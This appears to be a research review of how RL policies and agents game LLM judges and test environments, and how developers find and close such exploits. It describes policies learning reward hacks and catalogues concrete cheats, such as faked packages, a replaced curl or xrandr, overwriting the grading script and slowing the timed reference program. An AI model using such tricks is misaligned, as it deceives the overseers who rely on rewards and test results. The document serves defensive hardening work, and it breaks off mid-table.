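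Asking a judge to reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts does not reliably prevent it from being fooled. This lowered the average rate at which Qwen2.5-72B was fooled from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 12.6% to 40.4%. Using several different judges may also help less than expected. Gupta and Joshi report that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that their combined votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

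### Searching for strings automatically

A fixed list of test answers includes only those its writer thought of, so it can miss similar answers that also fool the verifier. Zhao and colleagues found that "mental process", a phrase similar to one on their list, fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of arithmetic questions.

Li and colleagues automated the search and did without a starting list. Their judges answer only "Yes" or "No". Before answering, such a judge computes a score for each word, and the verdict depends on the difference:

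F = score of "No" − score of "Yes"

The judge rejects the answer if F is positive and accepts it if F is negative. The search gives the judge's model a question and a cue for the last step of a solution, then collects likely continuations of one to seven tokens. It replaces the policy's answer with each continuation and keeps those that make F negative. Strings that work on many questions rank highest. Li and colleagues wanted strings that a policy might plausibly try during training. Older methods optimise a string directly against a model and tend to produce character sequences that no model would write unprompted.

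The researchers ran the search on six general-purpose judges and four sets of questions, for a total of 24 combinations. In 22 of them, the strings overturned more than 90% of the judge's correct rejections. This rate counts a question as a success if any string in the pool worked, and one pool held 936 strings. The median single string overturned about 30%. When the researchers added a string to the end of a complete wrong solution, the rates also fell to 58.1% for Omni-Judge, 27.5% for a small Llama model and at most 23% for the Qwen and Gemma judges. The 90% figure is best taken as an upper limit, since a policy gets only a handful of attempts at a question in each round and does not start with a list of 936 candidates.

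Filtering suspicious characters out of answers is an easy defence, but it works well for only some judges. Li and colleagues removed every string that contained special symbols, role labels, verdict words or phrases pointing to the reference answer. With the remaining strings, the rate at which Omni-Judge was fooled fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3-30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%. The word "Okay" followed by a comma overturned between 50% and 87% of rejections, depending on the dataset, and no filter could sensibly ban it.

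All these judges output their verdict directly, as xVerify does, so a direct verdict cannot fully explain why xVerify resisted the 13 patterns. Its training probably matters too.

### Retraining judges on the attacks

Both teams used their findings to make judges harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues generated 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and mixed them with 160,000 ordinary grading examples. None of the fragments was one of the ten test strings. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted the test strings in only 0.1% of attempts and agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. Most of the improvement came from the ordinary examples. The underlying model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted the strings in 12.6% of attempts before any training as a judge, and in 1.1% after other researchers had trained it on the ordinary examples alone.

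Li and colleagues later tested both judges with their own strings, again replacing the whole answer. On MATH, at least one string fooled the judge trained without the fragments on 10.8% of questions and Master-RM on 9.6%. Training on the 20,000 fragments had taught Master-RM to reject stock openings but gave it almost no protection against strings found by a different search.

Li and colleagues retrained each judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers in untidy formats, and half were wrong answers, including bare attack strings and strings placed inside plausible solutions. They then tested the judges on strings that the search had found on other model families. Qwen3-30B's acceptance rate for these strings fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, and it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. Omni-Judge did not improve at first, because a few kinds of string dominated its training examples. When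 the team sorted the same strings into nine kinds and used each kind equally often, its rate fell from 32.3% to 10.0%. A tester who collects attacks for retraining should therefore look for more kinds of string before collecting more of each kind.

The team also trained policies against Qwen3-30B before and after its retraining, which few studies of attacks on judges do. They trained a very small model on MATH problems, with ten runs per judge. Of the 8,000 answers in each run, the original judge wrongly accepted 655 on average, and the retrained judge 42. The policy learned to exploit the original judge on a large scale in five runs, and the retrained judge in none. On arithmetic problems, this happened in three runs with the original judge and none with the retrained one.

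In 88% of the cases that the original judge wrongly accepted, the policy had submitted an empty answer. The automated search could not have found this exploit, because its shortest candidates were one token long, but a tester could have found it by submitting an empty answer. The retraining still reduced the number of accepted empty answers from 11,594 to 74, which was fortunate because it was not aimed at them.

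For two other judges, the search results did not match what happened in training. The strings fooled Omni-Judge on more than 96% of questions in three of the four sets, but the small policy never found such strings, and its training did not collapse. The strings fooled general-verifier on fewer than 4% of questions in every set, yet training with it collapsed in all five runs. In those runs, the policy's solutions broke off before reaching an answer, and the judge made up the missing answer and approved it. The outcome depends on the training set-up as well as on the judge. When Huang and colleagues used general-verifier after a rule-based check, with a larger policy, results on their second maths dataset improved from 58.7 with rules alone to 60.6, and they reported hacking only with their own judge.

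### Training an adversary

An adversary that learns from the verifier's scores can write complete responses, not just short strings. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a method that uses such an adversary against reward models, which give each response a numerical score instead of a yes or no. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other.

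The adversary searches for responses that the target model scores higher than a good ordinary response, but that have very high uncertainty, as measured with the help of a second reward model. High uncertainty suggests that a response is unlike the training data and probably poor. The researchers add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data, each marking the adversary's response as the worse of the two. They then train a new reward model from scratch and attack it. They stop after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeds.

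That result applies only to this adversary. Master-RM had also become nearly immune to the attack its makers tested, but a different search still found strings that fooled it. The method also infers from the uncertainty that a response is bad, and this will sometimes be wrong. An unusual but good response could enter the data as a bad example, and the new reward model would learn to score such responses lower.

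### Code-like messages in Gaia2

Gaia2 is a benchmark from Meta in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its verifier compares the agent's state-changing actions, such as sending an email, with a list of reference actions. It uses rules to compare details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judge to compare free text, such as the wording of a message.

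Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, used an early version of this verifier to train a policy. Some tasks require only one state-changing action, a message telling the user the answer. On these tasks, the policy learned to fill the message with strings that resembled increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge. One task was to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. The policy promised the result in its message, then wrote a long series of nested conditions like those a program uses to fill in a template. The judge accepted the message even though it named nobody. The team then had the judge also check the style of each message on every task, and saw no further reward hacking in follow-up experiments.

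Froger and colleagues test the verifier without a policy by altering the reference actions. Some alterations are known to keep the actions correct and others to break them, as in Xin's tests of maths verifiers. The team says these tests are quick but "only catch anticipated behaviors", so it also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. The verifier agreed with 98% of the labels, and 99% of the runs it accepted were correct. When a language model judged the runs from all the actions and criteria at once, only 53% of those it accepted were correct. The 450 runs came from various models attempting the benchmark. These models had no particular reason to write template code, so a verifier could do very well on their runs and still fail against a policy trained on its verdicts.

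A test run before training would almost certainly not have included the string that the Gaia2 policy learned. Altering a reference message produces a wrong name or a missing detail, not a page of template code. The patterns that Huang and colleagues collected come a little closer, since they include gibberish and snippets of web code, but those snippets only contain a claim that the answer is correct, whereas the policy's message looked like an attempt to compute the answer. The search by Li and colleagues stops at seven tokens, which is too short for a page of code. A trained adversary would have had a better chance of finding the string, because the policy's strings grew more complex as it learned from the judge's verdicts, and an adversary could have learned the same way.

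A tester might also have found the fault without that particular string. Any message that names no contact is a wrong answer to the calendar question, so the tester can pad such messages with different kinds of filler and check whether the judge accepts any. This would probably have exposed the fault if the tester had thought to use code as filler, and enough of it to overwhelm the judge.

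## How do agents and people search an environment for exploits, and what have they found?

Fuzzers and attack strings test a verifier on finished answers. Many newer environments give the policy a computer to work on, and the verifier inspects its final state. An exploit may then take a dozen commands, for example to write a fake program, install it and start it under the expected name. To find exploits like that, a developer needs a person or an agent (a language model that runs commands and reads the results) to work in the environment and try to cheat.

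### Telling an agent to cheat

Zhong and colleagues have published their prompts and settings. Before any attack, a model tries to solve the task honestly, and the researchers drop the task if the model fails four times. A dropped task may be impossible or just hard. Anthropic has found that environments that are impossible to solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, as hackable ones do.

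The attacking agent then receives the task in a fresh container, a sealed-off copy of the task's computer. A note after the task description says not to solve the task normally but to find the easiest way to fake a passing result. On KernelBench, the note also explains that researchers are studying how agents exploit benchmarks in order to build more robust ones. Such an explanation may help with models trained not to cheat. A prompt in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) goes further and tells the model that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

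When the agent finishes, the verifier scores the attempt. If the score is too low, a language model summarises what the agent tried, and the next attempt starts with that summary and the verifier's output. The prompt advises the agent to work out why the verifier rejected the attempt, since a small change is sometimes enough to pass. After three failures in a row, the search stops and the task counts as robust against this agent.

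Retries help less than the success rate of a single attempt suggests. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro three attempts at each of 102 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands. It cheated successfully in 23.2% of attempts. If every task had been equally easy to exploit, at least one of the three attempts would have succeeded on 1 − (1 − 0.232)³ = 55% of tasks. The actual figure was 37.3%, because the successes clustered on the same tasks. After a few attempts on a task fail, changing the model, the prompt or the information the agent has may therefore help more than running the same attack again.

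An agent told to cheat may also attack the machine it runs on. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to have the model itself check the sandbox before each evaluation. The model studies the sandbox's configuration, then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, and the sandbox has no internet access and ideally sits inside a second sandbox. Anthropic wrote these rules for cybersecurity evaluations, but they also suit exploit searches, which likewise encourage a model to look for ways around obstacles.

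### Deciding which attempts cheated

Some agents ignore the instruction to cheat and do the task, so a passing score does not prove that the verifier has a fault. In Zhong and colleagues' largest search, 4,848 attempts passed. A language model judge read the record of each one and labelled 75% as cheating, and the researchers discarded the rest as honest solutions. They then inspected the first 49 environments in which the judge had confirmed at least one cheat, and found no false alarms. They report no similar check of the discarded attempts, so some of those may have been real exploits.

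A judge catches more cheating when its input includes the attacker's reasoning. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score the same cheating attempts with different amounts of information, using a threshold at which it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. It caught 82% of the cheating attempts when given the full reasoning, 62% when a model had reworded the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44% when given only the commands and their results. In a search before training, the agent has been told to cheat, so it has no reason to hide its plan. The same judge would probably miss more cheating by a policy in training, which may not describe what it is doing as cheating.

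Developers can detect exploits without a judge by making the task impossible. For example, if they change the tests to contradict the task description, any attempt that passes must have cheated. Zhong and colleagues describe earlier work that used such tasks to measure how often models exploit tests. This method works well for detecting exploits that work on any tests, such as replacing the program that runs them. It can miss exploits that depend on a gap in the original tests, since those tests have changed.

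Judges also have to classify minor shortcuts. Bercovich and colleagues' judge sorted attempts into serious exploits, non-serious hacks, honest solutions and attempts that earned nothing. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which reuses their data, the attempts labeled as hacks include both serious and non-serious ones. Hack totals from this dataset therefore include some cheating that a developer might tolerate.

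### The Terminal Wrench search

Terminal Wrench is a public collection of hackable environments from five benchmarks of command-line tasks. Four belong to or derive from the Terminal-Bench family. The fifth, SETA, supplies most of the tasks, which were generated automatically. Bercovich and colleagues ran more than 40,000 attempts on 1,860 tasks, about 22 per task, using several models and versions of the prompt. A model cheated successfully at least once on 395 tasks. The team attacked those tasks again with a single prompt and three models, and confirmed that 331 were hackable.

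The published set contains 6,289 deliberate attempts to cheat on the confirmed tasks.

| Model | Cheated and passed | Solved the task honestly | Earned no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,119 (45%) | 1,027 (42%) | 316 (13%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,495 (69%) | 38 (2%) | 630 (29%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,018 (61%) | 151 (9%) | 495 (30%) |

Claude solved the task honestly in 42% of its attempts, although the prompt told it to cheat. It is unclear from these figures whether it was reluctant to cheat or found the honest route easier. A developer can't learn from an honest solution whether an exploit exists, so these attempts didn't help the search. A developer using only Claude would have needed more attempts, or a more persuasive prompt, to find as many exploits as Gemini did.

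Of the 3,632 cheating attempts, 2,243 passed the tests with a program that did none of the real work, and 1,071 fabricated the expected output. More technical attacks were less common. The agent read the verifier's code or an answer key in 529 attempts, and replaced or altered system programs or libraries in 428. An attempt can belong to more than one category.

Most of the examples Zhong and colleagues describe exploit a verifier that checks a by-product of the work. In one task, the agent had to write a script that reads a disk's diagnostic data and reports on the disk's health. The test files had names such as `healthy_ssd` and `failing_hdd`, so the agent's script ignored the data and based its report on the filename. In another task, the agent had to add a setting that makes a service wait for its disk before starting. It added the setting as a comment, which has no effect, and passed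 because the verifier only searched the file for the right words.

A third case was less clearly cheating. The task told the agent to find suspicious web requests by capturing network traffic, but the agent read the addresses from the application's source code instead. Its report was correct, and an engineer who only wanted the addresses might prefer the quicker method. But if the task was meant to teach a policy to analyse traffic, rewarding this report would not do that.

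A single task can have several unrelated exploits. SETA task 1219 asks the agent to set up a virtual display, so that a server without a monitor can take screenshots at three resolutions. The standard tool `xrandr` should then list all three. Agents passed without a working display in three ways:

- They built empty software packages with the names of the required display driver and tools, so that the system listed them as installed.
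- They started a dummy process whose name looked like a running display server, and wrote the files that the startup script would have left behind.
- They replaced `xrandr` with a short script that prints the three resolutions.

If a developer checked only that `xrandr` was the genuine program, the other two exploits would still work. A search that stops at the first success would find only one of the three, and the developer might fix that one and train with the other two still in the environment.

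### How many tasks are hackable?

Three papers by overlapping teams give different totals for this search, although each reports the same 3,632 cheating attempts.

| Paper | Hackable tasks | Tasks searched | Hackable in Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues, April 2026 | 331 | 1,860 | 14 of 89 |
| Zhong and colleagues, June 2026 | 323 | 1,968 | 13 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues, October 2026 | 409 | 1,860 | 47 of 89 |

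The two totals for tasks searched differ because one counts duplicates. The five benchmarks contain 1,968 tasks in total, but the original Terminal-Bench shares 88 with version 2.0 and 20 with another of the five, which leaves 1,860 distinct tasks. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates from the hackable tasks but not from the tasks searched, so their 16% is slightly too low. Removing duplicates from both gives 17%.

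The rise from 323 to 409 is harder to explain. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, so the whole increase comes from the Terminal-Bench family, where the count rose from 85 to 171. Recounting the same attacks can hardly explain this, because Bercovich and colleagues place all 3,632 cheating attempts in 331 tasks, and even their looser first stage found only 395 candidates. Zeng and colleagues must have used additional evidence or a different rule for calling a task hackable, but it is unclear which.

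Later attacks suggest that the smaller totals miss many hackable tasks. Zhong and colleagues ran further experiments on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, 28 of which their original search had found hackable. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made three new blind attempts at each task, it passed 43, and a judge confirmed that it had cheated on 36. Gemini had also taken part in the original search, so the increase can't be due to a newer model. The 16% is therefore best read as a minimum, and for Terminal-Bench 2.0 the October count of 47 out of 89 may well be closer to the truth than 13.

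### Letting the agent read the verifier

During training, the policy usually sees the task and its workspace but not the verifier's code. A searcher with the same view is called a blind attacker. Developers can also let their searcher read the verifier's code, which makes it a verifier-aware attacker. Zeng and colleagues compared the two kinds of attacker on the 102 Terminal-Bench tasks before making any repairs. The table counts an attack only if it earned the reward and a judge confirmed the cheating.

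| Attacker | Blind, per attempt | Blind, per task | Verifier-aware, per attempt | Verifier-aware, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 37.3% | 83.3% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 68.6% | 82.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 87.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |

Gemini with the code cheated on more tasks than Opus 5 did without it, so access to the code can make up for a weaker searcher. This is encouraging for developers who want to prepare for a policy stronger than any model now available. Without the code, the best attacker in this table exploited more than twice as many tasks as Gemini, which suggests that a count of hackable tasks quickly goes out of date as models improve.

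Attackers who read the code can also think of exploits that blind attackers rarely do. One KernelBench task asks for a faster program for 3D average pooling, which averages small blocks of data. A verifier-aware agent noticed that the score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so slowing the reference also raises the score. The agent's code searched Python's memory for the reference program and changed it to perform useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The verifier reported a 93,862-fold speed-up.

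Verifier-aware agents exploited this idea twice, but blind agents never did in 49 attempts at the same task. Zhong and colleagues don't report the number of verifier-aware attempts, so the success rates can't be compared. The blind agents could have used the idea too, since the team's standard KernelBench prompt contains the formula. Reading the code seems to have led the verifier-aware agents to attack the reference's running time.

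Verifier-aware searches also keep finding new exploits for longer. When Zhong and colleagues alternated attacks with repairs on KernelBench, blind attackers ran out of new exploits after two to five rounds. A searcher with access to the code and to repairs from other tasks was still finding new ones when the run ended after 14 rounds. Zeng and colleagues repeated their search and repairs on Terminal-Bench with a blind searcher. After those repairs, Opus 5 cheated successfully in 25.8% of blind attempts, compared with 12.1% after repairs based on a search that had read the code.

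A verifier-aware agent also finds exploits that a policy would almost never discover, such as overwriting an internal variable whose name it could only know from the source code. Repairing such faults takes effort, and every added check may reject some honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues therefore prompt the agent not to use exploits that it would have almost no chance of finding without the code. By default, they also remove its access to the code for the last two of ten rounds, so that the search ends with attacks made with only the access a policy would have.

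### Training the searcher

A developer can also train a model to search for exploits. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, by training them further on examples of known exploits. It then tested them on 13 types of exploit that the training had not included. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, each model found about 35% of them, so some of what they learned carried over to new types.

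Qwen's exploit rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It fell below 5% when the prompt did not ask for exploits, while GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases. A developer who ran Qwen on the tasks without asking it to cheat would have concluded that the environments were much safer than they were.

A developer can search for exploits with a short trial run, which involves training a copy of the policy in the environment, inspecting the attempts that earn high rewards, repairing the faults and discarding the copy. The trial uses the same model and rewards as the real run, and it can find exploits that nobody thought to try, such as the empty answers that Li and colleagues' policy submitted to its judge. The developer could also give the copy extra reward for each exploit that a judge confirms. This would encourage searching more directly, but it would give the copy different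 incentives from the policy.

A trial of 100 steps would have missed the single-bracket answer that Huang and colleagues' policy learned much later, and Li and colleagues' repeated runs showed that one run may not be enough. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes training runs in environments with hidden rewards planted to study when exploits emerge. It argues that exploits depend on the dynamics of training as well as on vague or fragile rewards. If that is right, a trial with a different policy or different training settings could miss exploits that the real run finds.

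### Audits of training environments

Benchmarks are easy to audit because they are public, but developers keep most of their training environments private. This makes Anthropic's figure useful: it flagged over 10% of its training environments during its April 2026 freeze. Anthropic does not say how many of these were hackable rather than broken or misconfigured, so the share that a policy could exploit may be much smaller.

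That 10% can't be compared directly with Terminal Wrench's 16%. Terminal Wrench counted tasks on which an agent had cheated, whereas Anthropic counted everything that needed fixing. Anthropic's environments had also been through earlier checks. By that spring the company was automatically reviewing every environment before and during training, so many of the flagged environments had presumably passed that review at least once. Anthropic used the freeze to rebuild its review process and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. Every repaired environment then had to pass the new review before it could be used in another training run.

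Xiaomi released more than 7,000 training environments with its MiMo-V2.6 models in September 2026 (TuttoAndroid, *Xiaomi apre a tutti MiMo-V2.6*, 2026). *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports a higher figure for these environments, stating that two-thirds of them had leaks in their Git logs. Git records a project's history, so if a task asks for a bug fix and the history includes the later change that fixed it, an agent can read the answer with one command.

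CMLKevin and Sun refer readers to a post by the evaluation company Vals AI, but don't say how many environments anyone examined or whether an agent could reach the correct fix in each one. They are also seeking funding and partners for a service that audits such environments. The figure is second-hand, and the true share of environments with a usable leak could be lower.

This kind of fault is plausible, however. Zhong and colleagues cite a report of agents searching the Git history for answers in SWE-bench. They also cite a similar leak in another programming benchmark, Commit0, exposed by a tool that compares agents' behaviour across many runs and picks out unusual patterns. A script can find such leaks without an agent by listing every change stored in the task's copy of the project and reporting any that came after the task's starting point. Developers could run it on all 7,000 environments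 and use agents only for faults that a script cannot recognise.

### What people find that agents miss

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, published *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*. Zhong and colleagues report that the team identified seven attack patterns that achieved close to 100% success across eight benchmarks, but they do not say whether that rate is a share of attempts or of tasks.

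Such high success comes partly from attacking testing machinery that tasks share. An attack of this kind, like the replaced clock in KernelBench, can work on every task. Most Terminal Wrench exploits, such as the one involving filenames in the disk test, are specific to one task. In Terminal-Bench, the tests ran in the same container the agent had just used, with the same permissions, so an agent could leave behind altered programs that the verifier would then use.

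Zhong and colleagues took eight exploits of this kind from the Berkeley post and a public discussion on GitHub. People had proposed all eight, and the researchers knew of no agent that had used any of them unprompted. One replaces `curl`, a standard download tool, so that the verifier downloads doctored testing software that reports a pass. Another leaves a program running in the background that waits for the verifier's script to appear, then overwrites it with a single line that grants the reward.

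The team described each exploit to Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked it to carry the exploit out once on each of the 77 tasks. Before any repairs, the background-program exploit earned the reward in 87.3% of attempts and the replaced-`curl` exploit in 31.9%. Across three such experiments, every task had at least one successful hinted attack, while unhinted attacks by the same model worked on 70.1% of tasks. Some of the gap is because the hinted attacks had more tries per task, but they also succeeded more often per attempt, at 51.6% against 42.3%. Gemini could already carry out these exploits, and its main limitation was in finding them.

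Outside ideas helped much less on KernelBench. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 publicly reported exploits, some from people and some from models in training, and gave them to Gemini as hints. The hinted attacks succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 76% when Gemini chose its own method. Some of the hinted exploits were probably weaker than what it would have tried anyway. Agents also found exploits that were missing from the public reports, including the slowed reference program, even though people had been publishing KernelBench exploits for over a year. An agent search can therefore find new exploits even when people have already reported many.

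### Why people cannot search everything

Human review improves environments. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review, and predicts that the new version will contain fewer unknown exploits. Terminal-Bench is small and widely used, so many people have a reason to examine it, but a training set of thousands of environments used by only one company has no such community to review it.

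The main obstacle to searching by hand is the amount of work. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 40,000 attempts in the Terminal Wrench search would need more than three years of full-time work just to read what the agents did. Inventing a new exploit for each of the 1,860 tasks would take far longer. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers reviewed only the tasks that an automated filter had flagged.

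Human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by spring 2026. Automated tools searched for exploits, but a person had to decide each flagged case, and the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. CMLKevin and Sun, drawing on conversations with employees, say that Chinese AI companies typically assign too few people to this work, partly because managers are unwilling to slow development.

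People are most useful when one idea applies to many environments. A person who thinks of replacing `curl` can describe the exploit once, and an agent can then try it on every task with little further human work. Terminal-Bench already combines human and agent search. For version 2.0, its maintainers had an agent try once to exploit each task, then reviewed the records by hand. Zeng and colleagues say the project has since adopted an early version of their automated loop, in which agents attack each task repeatedly.

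## How are exploits closed off without rejecting honest solutions?

After a search finds an exploit, someone has to change the environment so that the exploit no longer earns reward. The change can fail by leaving a slightly different version of the exploit open, or by rejecting honest solutions too. In the extreme case, a verifier that rejects every solution can't be cheated but is useless for training.

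Studies of hardening report an honest solve rate alongside the attack success rate. The honest solve rate is how often the verifier accepts the result when an agent is asked to do the task normally. It depends on the agent's skill as well as the verifier, so the change after hardening matters more than the level.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues automate the repairs with three agents: a hacker that attacks the verifier, a fixer that edits it, and a solver that attempts the task honestly. Their loop works as follows:

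1. **Attack.** The hacker makes up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and edits a copy of the environment to block it.
3. **Validate.** The solver attempts the task once in the edited environment.
4. **Commit or revert.** If the solver passes, the edited copy replaces the original. If it fails, the loop discards the edit, and the fixer tries again with the same exploit and a log of the solver's failure.
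5. **Repeat.** The hacker attacks the repaired version, for up to ten rounds.

The fixer may change the tests and the files that build the task's container, but not the instructions or the reference solution. It can also mark an attack as a legitimate solution, and the loop stops if the fixer does this three times in a row.

Repeating the attack matters because many tasks, like the virtual-display task described earlier, have several exploits. Once a repair blocks one, the next hacker has to look for another, which the fixer can then repair.

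### Sharing repairs between tasks

KernelBench tasks share their evaluation code, so 100 separate loops would each have to rediscover the replaced-clock exploit and write their own repair. Zhong and colleagues avoid this with a shared pool, a Git repository that every loop in a batch can read and change. The fixer is told to add only general repairs, such as protecting the clock, and not repairs specific to its own task.

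When the pool contains new repairs, a loop spends its next round importing them instead of attacking. It must attack in the round after that, so a task can't only copy repairs from others. The loops wait for one another at the end of each round so that they all start the next with the same pool.

Over 14 rounds on KernelBench, 45 tasks contributed 171 changes to the pool. Task 001 is to write a kernel that multiplies two square matrices. All the defences in its final verifier came from 13 other tasks.

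| Defence in task 001 | How it works |
|---|---|
| Separate processes | The reference and the submission can't alter each other |
| Saved originals | The verifier keeps its own copies of built-in functions before loading the submission |
| Inspection block | The submission can't look into the verifier's running code |
| Deferred-work check | The verifier rejects outputs that postpone the calculation until after the timing |
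| Stricter timing | The clock waits for every GPU stream, and the warm-up varies at random |
| Unpredictable seeds | The submission can't predict the random numbers behind the test inputs |

The idea of using separate processes came partly from the average-pooling task, where a hacker had slowed down the reference program. That exploit thus led to a defence on another task where nobody had yet tried the exploit. But the pool can spread a bad repair just as easily.

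### When repairs reject honest work

To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues validated patches with the reference solution instead of a solver agent. To stop submissions from inspecting the verifier, a fixer disabled a part of Python that `load_inline` needs. `load_inline` is a standard PyTorch function for compiling custom GPU code, and the task's instructions use it in their example. The reference solution never calls `load_inline`, so it still passed, and the loop accepted the patch.

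The researchers later tested the verifiers with about 50 honest kernels from each of two stronger models. The table shows the share of these kernels that each version of the verifier accepted.

| Version | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini, after relaxing | Opus, after relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 90% | – | – |
| Round 5 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |
| Round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |
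| Round 11 | 94% | 22% | 98% | 92% |
| Round 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 98% | 92% |

The recovery in round 11 was an accident. While importing repairs from the pool, the fixer tested a sample solution that used `load_inline`, saw it fail, and narrowed the block. In the next two rounds, it imported the broad block again from other tasks, where no fixer had run that test.

Opus's 22% in round 11 revealed a second fault in the verifier, which now ran each timed trial in a new thread to catch submissions that did their work in the background. Opus often wrote kernels that opened their own connection to Nvidia's maths library on the first run, which stopped working in the next thread. Gemini's kernels still passed because they usually used PyTorch's shared connection. A developer who had tested only with Gemini would have seen 94% and probably thought the verifier was fine.

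To relax the defences, the researchers showed the fixer one honest kernel that failed and asked for the smallest edit that would let it pass. The edit removed both faults, and from round 8 onwards the relaxed verifiers still rejected every attack in the test. In round 5, however, the same edit raised the success rate of Gemini's unhinted attacks from 0% to 61%. The round 5 verifier had seemed secure largely because the fault that blocked honest kernels also blocked attacks.

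Before it was relaxed, the round 5 verifier rejected every honest kernel in the test but still accepted 5% of Gemini's hinted attacks and 15% of Opus's. Training with it could have done more harm than training with the original verifier, because a policy could have earned reward mainly by cheating.

On Terminal-Bench, Zhong and colleagues used a solver agent, which reduced over-tightening but did not prevent it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solve rate on 77 tasks fell from 76.1% to 65.2% of attempts. One task was to debug a logistic regression, a simple statistical model. The hacker faked the signal that the calculation had finished, so the fixer compared the submission's gradients (the slopes that guide the fitting) with those of a reference. This stopped the fake but also rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a common adjustment that changes the gradients.

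One honest attempt is a weak test of whether a patch rejects correct solutions. Even if the solver always does the task correctly, a patch that rejects a fifth of correct solutions has an 80% chance of passing validation. If five patches each reject a fifth of the correct solutions that the previous patches accept, the final verifier accepts only 0.8⁵ = 33% of correct solutions, even though every patch passed validation.

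The honest solve rate also fell further with more thorough hardening. In a comparison with a pooled starting rate of 79.2%, it fell to 77.0% with a blind hacker and the shared pool, to 72.6% with a hacker that could read the verifier but no pool, and to 64.8% with a hacker that could read the verifier and the shared pool. That last version stopped the most unhinted attacks, so a developer can't choose the most thorough search without checking how it affects honest solutions.

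### Grading in a separate sandbox

Zeng and colleagues changed the loop mainly by moving the verifier out of the agent's reach and adding more checks on each repair.

Terminal-Bench originally ran its tests in the agent's own container. The new system first runs the reference solution in a disposable container and records which files the solution changes. It uses these files to make a list of outputs to grade. After each attempt, it copies only the listed files into a fresh container, where the verifier runs. A replaced download tool or a program left running in the background stays behind in the agent's container.

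This separation provides much of the protection against known exploits. When Zeng and colleagues ran the full loop without it, Opus 5's hinted attacks succeeded in 82.0% of attempts, up from 5.2%. For attacks that could read the verifier's code, the success rate rose from 63.1% to 92.8%.

The list of outputs also needs repairs, because the first version is deliberately broad and usually includes the whole working directory. A file copied into the new container can carry an exploit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. SWE-bench restores the test files it knows about before running them, but it leaves new files in place. A nine-line settings file, which the testing program loads automatically, can change every test result to a pass. If the verifier's container received only the source files that needed fixing, this settings file would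 not reach it.

The fixer in the new loop can therefore shorten the list as well as edit the verifier. When Zeng and colleagues froze the list, Opus 5's verifier-aware attacks succeeded in 86.6% of attempts.

Separation protects KernelBench less well because the verifier has to run the submitted kernel to time it. The team therefore also moved the timing into a process that the submission could not control. Attackers that could read the code still found exploits on nearly every task, and the loop had to deal with those.

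### Three checks on each repair

Before the loop accepts a repair, the repair must pass three checks, or gates:

- **Patch review.** A model compares the environment before and after. It rejects patches that hide the tests, replace a real check with an empty one, or demand more numerical precision than the benchmark does.
- **Replay.** The system reruns a collection of known honest solutions, and every usable one must pass.
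- **Fresh attempt.** A solver attempts the task from the original instructions, without seeing the verifier or any earlier solution. If it passes, its solution joins the collection where possible.

When a patch fails, the fixer receives the reasons and can try again. If the fresh attempt failed, a second solver may try the task while able to read the verifier's code, to help the fixer work out what the patched verifier now requires.

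The `pytorch-model-cli` task shows why replaying known solutions alone isn't enough. The agent has to build a command-line tool that classifies images, and a hacker had looked up the answers by filename. The fixer added checks on the image contents and shortened the list of outputs. All 11 known solutions passed. A fresh solver then wrote a correct tool that failed in the verifier's container because it depended on a file missing from the list. The fixer added that file and kept the new checks. All 11 known solutions and another fresh attempt then passed.

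Zeng and colleagues measured each gate's effect by removing that gate and rerunning the loop on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The table gives Opus 5's honest solve rate per attempt.

| Version | Honest solve rate |
|---|---|
| Before hardening | 93.1% |
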